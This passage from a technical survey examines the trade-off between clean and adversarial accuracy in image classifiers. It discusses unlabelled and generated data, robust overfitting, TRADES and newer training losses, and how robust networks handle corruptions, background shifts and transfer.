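In the regression example, the new model must still predict 1 for both the point and its perturbed copy. Among the weights that meet this condition, training selects those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. A departure from the ordinary model on the second input now counts ten times as much as one on the first, so the first two weights become 10/11 and 1/11. The clean error falls to 0.09, well below the ordinary model's.

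Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model it started from, and its robust error equals its clean error. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

### Whether more data always narrows the gap

On subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated that enough images would close the gap. That is a long extrapolation, because the gap is still 7.9 points with the full training set. It also fits poorly with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small and reduced it when the set was large. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the disagreement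 on MNIST to the networks' starting weights. With the starting weights they used, adversarial training helped most on small samples, and both methods converged to the same low error on large ones.

Theory allows for both patterns. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple models that extra data can widen the gap, and works out when, if ever, the gap begins to shrink. A companion paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), finds that more data can even make the robust model worse on clean inputs.

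In the linear model of Min and colleagues, more data can worsen clean performance by making robust training less likely to keep a useful feature. Take a single feature whose mean is 1 times the label and whose standard deviation is 2, with a weight between −1 and 1. Robust training multiplies each training value by its label and averages the results. If the average is larger than ε in absolute value, the feature gets full weight, with the sign of the average. Otherwise it gets none. Let ε = 1.2, so that the attacker can reverse the feature. With four examples, the feature gets full weight with the right sign 42% of the time and with the wrong sign 1% of the time, so the learner often keeps a useful feature by luck. With 100 examples it keeps the feature only 16% of the time, and with very many it almost never does.

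If ε is well below the feature's mean, every additional example helps. If ε is just below the mean, performance improves with more data, then deteriorates, then improves again, and the range of sample sizes over which it deteriorates becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the mean. More data can therefore make up for a shortage of examples but cannot remove a conflict in the distribution, where they only make it clearer that a robust model must stop using the feature. This evidence comes from simple models (mixtures of normal distributions, support vector machines, linear regression and a two-dimensional toy problem), so it does not show which case photographs resemble.

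### Robust overfitting

When training data is limited, robust accuracy can also fall as training continues. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested whether adversarially trained networks do the same. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate (the size of each weight update) tenfold after passes 100 and 150, and measured test accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

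The table compares the network's highest robustness with its average robustness over the last five epochs, for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, at the robust peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
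| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 8.2 points. Someone tracking only clean accuracy would have kept training without noticing the loss of robustness. The ImageNet figures are less reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, and its results varied widely from one pass to the next.

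The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When 1,000 held-out training images were used to choose the stopping point, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, close to its best possible 53.3%. Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods, and much of the apparent progress in algorithms was due to when training stopped. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point on the test set, reached 57.7% robust accuracy. TRADES, a newer training loss, had a reported 56.6% with the same architecture and attack.

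Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Penalties on large weights, and augmentations that blank out part of an image or blend two images, did no better on their own than early stopping. Only additional images brought a clear improvement. The smaller network reached 59.8% with early stopping and 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier. One would expect this if a shortage of data causes the overfitting. Overfitting is also a danger for CLIP when its fine-tuning set is small.

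### Unlabelled images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took the extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset for *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compare several ways of using these images on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
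| Adversarial (PGD) | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training (PGD) | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training (TRADES) | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD, the unlabelled images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The robust gain is less impressive than it looks, because Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% against a similar attack with early stopping alone. The gain in clean accuracy is stronger evidence, because early stopping does not provide it. But the unlabelled images help ordinary training too. Compared with ordinary self-training on the same images, adversarial training lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy, down from 7.9 without the extra images. The extra images therefore removed a good part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 but did not eliminate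 it, although the theorem for linear regression gave some reason to hope they would.

Unlabelled images can greatly improve robustness because part of the task needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part, which measures ordinary classification, and a stability part, which measures whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. Any image, labelled or not, can be used to train a classifier for stability. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), adding unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement in robust accuracy that came from adding the same number of labelled ones.

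However, training only for consistent predictions on the unlabelled images, without using the ordinary model's labels, is not enough. Raghunathan and colleagues report that this method reached a clean accuracy of 83.2%, slightly less than TRADES achieved with no additional data.

### Generated images and the limits of scale

Collecting suitable images is slow and expensive, as Zhao and colleagues note, so researchers began generating them. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. By 2023, Wang and colleagues had used images generated this way to reach 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

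Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of differing quality, and with few exceptions each network saw each image only once. They then fitted several formulas to the results, one of which predicts the test loss as

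$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how closely the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones. The loss mixes clean and robust performance. The formula also predicted results for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

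According to the fitted formulas, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, so Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same computing budget. The largest run, on 500 million training samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, the best published CIFAR-10 result of its kind at the time. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% and 93.27%.

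Clean and robust accuracy are both far above the 87.3% and roughly 45% of early adversarial training, so most of that early loss was avoidable. It is harder to say how much of the trade-off remains. The clean score of 93.68% is close to the 95.2% of an ordinary network, but that network had no generated images to learn from, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. Larger networks, better training recipes and more computation contributed to the gains along with the extra data. The results are also limited to 32-by-32-pixel images, so they do not show what web-scale adversarial training can do for ImageNet or for models of images and text.

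According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90% even with an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the extrapolation spans almost nine orders of magnitude and the exact ceiling is uncertain. The slow gains from scale, however, are visible in the experiments themselves.

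Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong to find out what might cause a ceiling. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer clear. In 39% of those, most of the human participants made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

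The human benchmark is limited because it had only three participants, all from the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. Still, the images weaken the argument from human vision, which Raghunathan and colleagues use, as Nakkiran did. People are not always robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 either. A strong attack on a robust network sometimes turns a picture of a horse into something people no longer call a horse, and more training data cannot fix this because the original label is no longer right.

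## How the training loss sets the balance

The choice of loss can widely change a network's clean and robust accuracy, even with the same architecture and training images. Plain adversarial training computes the loss only on attacked images. This loss does not distinguish images the network misclassifies anyway from those it misclassifies only under attack, so it provides no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for a given budget.

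### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this distinction explicit. A classifier may misclassify the unaltered image, which is a natural error. Or it may label the unaltered image correctly while some altered version within the budget lies across the decision boundary, which is a boundary error. The two groups do not overlap, so their rates add up to the robust error:

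$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is 100% minus the clean accuracy, and the boundary error is the clean accuracy minus the robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under PGD-20, so its natural error is 12.70% and its boundary error is 40.26%. About three quarters of its errors under attack are on images that it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

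Reducing either the natural error or the boundary error can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which numbers are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every number lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the first classifier.

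### TRADES and its weight β

Gradient descent cannot reduce these error rates directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Zhang and colleagues replaced each rate with a smoother upper bound. With two classes, the network gives an image x a score f(x) whose sign determines the predicted class. If an altered image x′ lies across the boundary, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs and their product is negative. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is at least 1 whenever z is zero or negative. Averaging the hinge loss of f(x)f(x′) over all images, using the worst x′ for each, therefore gives a number at least as large as the boundary error.

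They proved that no tighter bound can hold for every data distribution, but the bound may still be loose for photographs. When they trained a network to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, the bound was about 1.2%, roughly twice the measured robust error.

The resulting method, TRADES, has this loss for any number of classes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

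The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's predicted probabilities for the clean image and for the attacked one. Zhang and colleagues write its weight as 1/λ, while later authors write it as β. Unlike in plain adversarial training, PGD ignores the label and searches for the image whose predictions differ most from the clean predictions. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because at the clean image the two predictions agree and the gradient is zero. The second term needs no labels, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

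Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each version with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Along this curve, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

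With a larger network, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy at β = 6. Raising β from 1 to 6 added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points in both cases, but these results predate AutoAttack. At β = 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues showed that part of its apparent advantage came from when training stopped.

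Changing β only selects a point on the curve. A new loss improves the curve itself if it raises one kind of accuracy without lowering the other, on the same data and network. The average of clean and robust accuracy, which some papers use to rank methods, is a poor test of this because it changes with β even when the method is the same. In the table above, it rises from 58.9% to 66.7% between β = 0.1 and β = 3.

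TRADES also has a weakness when there are many classes. According to *THAT* (2021), most of the second term comes from classes that the network gives almost no probability, although they hardly affect its prediction. *THAT* instead compares the network's internal features for the clean and attacked images, using a measure that depends mainly on the largest features.

### Margins wider than the attack requires

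The margin of an image is its distance from the decision boundary. To resist every attack of size ε, an image needs a margin just above ε. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than this in some attack directions. The extra width adds no robustness to attacks of size ε, but it can make the network misclassify clean images from the neighbouring class. The usual losses don't prevent this, because they keep falling as the network becomes more confident, even after it labels the attacked image correctly.

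A method called HAT adds a helper example for each training image. The helper lies in the same direction from the original image as the attacked image, but twice as far away, and its label is the class that an ordinary network assigns to the attacked image. The attacked image keeps its true label, so training pushes the decision boundary to somewhere between the two.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists HAT at 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. The paper's own run of plain adversarial training with the same architecture reached 56.56% and 25.02%. HAT's results come from an earlier publication, so the training settings may differ. On these figures, HAT gains clean accuracy but loses robustness, and does not clearly improve the trade-off between them.

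Wang, Ye and colleagues tested whether images near the decision boundary need the full attack during training. They counted an image as near the boundary if a network labels it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255) can make the network misclassify it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reduced the perturbation for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy barely changed, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. In their view, fully perturbing the near-boundary images only complicates the boundary, and the network learns nothing from it that carries over to new images.

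Their method, RAAT, therefore gives near-boundary images a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a consistency term. RAAT augments an image in two ways (with different crops or flips, for example), attacks both versions, and blends the results. It then trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. The table gives averages of three ResNet-18 runs at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. Cons-AT, an earlier method, makes predictions agree across two attacked versions of an image.

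| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, so it does shift the trade-off curve, but by one or two points at most. Cons-AT achieves most of the same gain, and RAAT's lead over it is about the size of the variation between runs. These scores are therefore little evidence that weaker attacks near the boundary cause the improvement. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added their ideas to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, both measures again rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

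### Hard examples

A network may be able to learn some training images robustly only by memorising them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during training. They argue that an attack increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones.

In a simple two-class model, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong class. For a correctly classified image at distance d from the boundary, that probability is 1/(1 + eᵈ). It is 27% for a hard image at distance 1 and 2% for an easy one at distance 4. An attack that moves both images one unit closer to the boundary raises these figures to 50% and 5%. The hard image already had more influence on training, and the attack adds far more to its influence than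 to the easy image's.

Lee and colleagues then removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images before adversarial training. Removing the easiest images barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 87.19% to 87.27%, but reduced robust accuracy from 51.80% to 49.71%. Removing the hardest raised robust accuracy to 53.36% but reduced clean accuracy to 84.70%. Hard images thus contribute to the trade-off, since what the network learns from them improves its accuracy on clean images and reduces its accuracy under attack.

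In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.31%, but robust accuracy hardly changed, from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels of these images evidently contributed almost nothing to robustness. A network trained with these images could classify up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them classified none correctly. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation, but part of the contrast arises because they had chosen images that networks tend to get wrong.

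The same process helps explain robust overfitting. In the reported training runs, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the hard training images.

These findings are compatible with those of Wang, Ye and colleagues, although the two studies concern different groups of images. Removing hard images lowers clean accuracy, but making the network fit them fully under attack seems to bring little benefit.

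Lee and colleagues' method keeps the hard images but weakens their labels. Ordinary label smoothing might replace "100% cat" with "90% cat" and spread the remaining 10% over the other classes. Their version, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), smooths the labels of harder images more. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the easiest image keeps its full label, while the hardest has only 50% on the correct class. The results below are for a WideResNet-28-10, a larger network than ResNet-18, at about 8/255.

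| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 87.19% | 51.80% | 62.88% | 27.36% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 62.28% | 28.05% |
| Equal label smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 63.02% | 27.67% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 62.95% | 29.33% |

DPLS raised robust accuracy by about two points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Equal smoothing did not achieve this, so matching the smoothing to difficulty matters. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, DPLS raised clean accuracy from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%.

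The robust scores come from Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a different attack from AutoAttack, so they are not directly comparable with AutoAttack scores. The choice of attack mattered most on SVHN, where DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the SVHN result resembles gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack but the model is not much more robust.

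Older remedies for robust overfitting also compete with DPLS. In a longer training run on CIFAR-10, DPLS reached 86.17% clean and 53.98% robust accuracy. Combining weight averaging with training on other networks' predictions gave 88.28% and 53.49%, which many users would prefer. Adding weight averaging to DPLS gave 87.14% and 55.91%.

### Opposing gradients and separate learners

Training on clean inputs can also raise a weight that training on attacked inputs lowers. In the worked example with one strong and many weak features, a weak feature has a mean of 0.15 times the label. Suppose its weight is positive and the loss falls in proportion to the score for the correct class. On clean inputs, the gradient raises the weight at a rate of 0.15. Under an attack of 0.3, the feature's mean becomes −0.15 times the label, and the gradient lowers the weight at the same rate. The two gradients cancel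 if the loss counts clean and attacked inputs equally, but training drives the weight to zero if the loss counts attacked inputs more.

Averaging the clean and attacked losses is therefore another way to choose a point on the curve. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with plain adversarial training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Averaging raised clean accuracy from 84.32% to 87.34% and reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.37% to 40.06%.

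Their own method, Generalist, avoids adding the two gradients at each step:

1. Train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, each with its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After every step, move a third set of weights, the global learner, slightly towards a weighted average of the two copies.
3. From epoch 75 of 120, periodically restart both copies from the global learner's weights.
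4. Keep only the global learner, which is no larger than an ordinary network.

Wang, Mo and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. WRN stands for wide residual network.

| Data and network | Plain adversarial, clean | Plain adversarial, robust | Generalist, clean | Generalist, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 89.09% | 46.07% |
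| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32% | 46.11% | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% | 23.87% | 62.97% | 23.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74% | 25.64% | 66.66% | 26.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 65.48% | 35.88% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 68.92% | 39.60% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row, so these results are the strongest evidence among the recent methods that changing the training can shift the trade-off curve. Clean accuracy rises least on ImageNet, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested on only 5,000 ImageNet images, so chance could account for part of those gains.

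Baseline results also vary between papers. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Mo and colleagues report 44.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Wang, Ye and colleagues report 46.74%. This difference is larger than Generalist's 1.7-point gain in robust accuracy with that network. Generalist also averages weights over time, which alone can improve robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues report 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training with weight averaging, using a close variant of ResNet-18. Generalist has higher clean accuracy than that model but lower robust accuracy, so part of its apparent shift in the trade-off may come from comparison with a weak baseline. Its result with a larger network on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, because its 91.03% clean and 52.91% robust accuracy also exceed RAAT's 87.54% and 51.76% with a network of similar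 size.

Averaging weights leaves some conflicts in place. When Wang, Mo and colleagues added a third copy trained on ℓ2 attacks, the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.11% to 63.40%, but its clean accuracy fell to 88.03% and its ℓ∞ robust accuracy to 43.23%. Their theorem on the global learner's error assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have. It also compares the global learner with a single set of weights, so it cannot guarantee high clean and robust accuracy together when the data make that impossible.

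### Separate normalisation layers

Another explanation for the conflict is that clean and attacked images can produce different average signals inside the network, even when they look the same to a person. Many image networks use batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts each internal signal's average over a batch and divides by its standard deviation. During testing, the layer uses averages stored from training. If a signal averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, a layer trained on equal numbers of both stores an average of 1. Subtracting this leaves the signal centred on −1 for clean images and +1 for attacked ones, so later layers receive badly centred signals from both.

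Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. The method passes clean images through a network's main normalisation layers and attacked images through an auxiliary set. All other weights are shared. Training minimises the sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, and the auxiliary layers are not needed afterwards. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, by 0.7 points over ordinary training. A larger version reached 85.5% without extra training images.

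Training on adversarial examples throughout therefore need not reduce clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had found that including clean images in every batch did not prevent the drop in clean accuracy on large training sets, but they did not separate the normalisation statistics. However, AdvProp does not provide a model that is both accurate and robust. At test time, the operator does not know which images an attacker has altered, so every image goes through the normalisation layers trained on clean images.

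## What robust image classifiers gain and lose on new data and new tasks

In most of the experiments so far, the test images came from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier also receives images that differ from its training set, even when nobody is attacking it. Adversarial training can help or hurt, depending on how the images differ. Common corruptions alter existing photographs, for example by adding noise or artificial fog. A natural distribution shift replaces the photographs with new ones of the same classes from another source. In transfer learning, the classes usually change too, and the developer retrains part or all of the network on labelled examples of the new task.

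### Noise, fog and the frequencies of an image

CIFAR-10-C, the usual test of corruptions, consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Earlier work had found that adversarial training improves accuracy on noisy images and many blurred ones, but reduces it on foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*.

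The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, describe gradual changes in brightness, while narrow stripes, or high frequencies, describe edges and fine texture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Fog adds mainly low frequencies. Lowering the contrast also changes mainly low frequencies, because moving every pixel towards the average brightness amounts to subtracting a faint copy of the photograph.

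Yin and colleagues added wave patterns, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, one at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the errors at each frequency. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary one, but more sensitive to the very lowest. When they added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

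They also put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies. Accuracy improved on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast, much as it does after adversarial training. This supports their explanation that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which helps only if the corruption leaves those frequencies intact.

The same shift helps explain the loss of clean accuracy. An ImageNet network still reached more than 50% accuracy when given only the high-frequency content of images, which is nearly invisible to people. Such patterns are plausible candidates for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Methods that discourage the use of high frequencies can considerably reduce clean accuracy, according to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021).

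However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that matched the frequencies of fog. Its accuracy on real fog corruptions fell from 96.06% to 90.90% at the mildest level and from 74.29% to 46.26% at the most severe.

The contrast between an object and its background may also matter. Suppose an object is 40 brightness steps darker than its background. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can narrow that difference by at most 16 steps. If the contrast falls to a quarter, the difference is only 10 steps, which the attacker could erase. A network that has learned to ignore changes of this size may therefore ignore the object too, which would make low contrast a particular problem for networks trained with large budgets.

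### Why a small budget works better for corruptions

Most tests of robust networks on corrupted images used networks trained to resist strong attacks. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) varied the perturbation budget, which limits how strong the training attacks can be. A ResNet-18 scored about 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. They argue that the larger budget lowers clean accuracy so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls too.

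The table gives their best result for each norm. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, the gain on corrupted images was only 0.9 points, so the CIFAR-10 result is a poor guide to how much training with a small perturbation budget will help on other datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell for the fog and contrast corruptions, although average accuracy across weather corruptions, which include fog, rose.

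Adversarial training also did better on CIFAR-10-C than training with random noise, which reached 80.5%. In an image with many pixels, random noise of a given strength nearly always has the same ℓ2 norm. For CIFAR-10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, this norm is close to 2.8. Training only on such images therefore includes almost no weaker noise, and Kireev and colleagues found that the network's loss was lowest near the training strength and higher for both stronger and weaker noise. Adding noise to only half of the training images reduced the problem. Adversarial training is not restricted to a single strength, because an attack may use any perturbation up to the budget.

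### When the background changes

Kireev and colleagues note an earlier finding that improving a classifier on artificially corrupted images does not necessarily improve it on real images from a new dataset. Corruptions degrade both the object and its surroundings, whereas new photographs may show an intact object in an unfamiliar place. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them can then fail on a cow at the beach.

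Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase this reliance on backgrounds. They separate core features, which determine the answer, from spurious features, which merely accompany them in the training data. In their model, a linear predictor with weights θ estimates a number from normally distributed inputs. If its ordinary mean squared error is σ², its squared error under attack is

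$$\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma^2+\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

An attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training therefore allows some extra error on unperturbed inputs if this makes the weights smaller.

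If a core feature and a background feature have almost the same value in every training example, a predictor can use either or both. With a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by at most ε. Splitting the weight equally between the two features barely changes the prediction on clean data but reduces the maximum shift to 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours using the background too. Splitting the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change both features by the full budget. But if the background feature is three times as large as the core feature, a predictor can put a weight of one third on the background instead of a weight of 1 on the core feature, which reduces the ℓ∞ attacker's maximum shift to ε/3. A predictor that relies on the background makes larger errors when the background no longer matches the object.

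In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training discards many weak features and keeps a strong one. An image's background can act as the strong feature, because small pixel changes cannot turn a sea into a meadow. The background is then robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but relying on it can still cause errors in a new setting.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five budgets for each attack. On ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to clean ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which consists of household objects that people photographed at home, the robust networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and the object's rotation as well as the background, so this result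 alone does not show that the background caused the extra loss.

ImageNet-9 better isolates a network's reliance on backgrounds. It sorts ImageNet objects into nine broad groups and pastes them onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same group or from a random one. The drop in accuracy from same-group to random backgrounds measures this reliance. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger drop than the ordinary network of the same architecture. For ResNet-50 at the largest ℓ2 budget, 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. Only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger drop than their ordinary counterparts, about as many as expected if ℓ∞ training had no effect.

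The Waterbirds dataset places land birds and water birds in front of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new final layer on these images, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than their ordinary counterparts. Robust networks may carry less detail about the birds, which would make the final layer depend more on the background. The larger gap would then come more from lost detail than from the attacker's budget.

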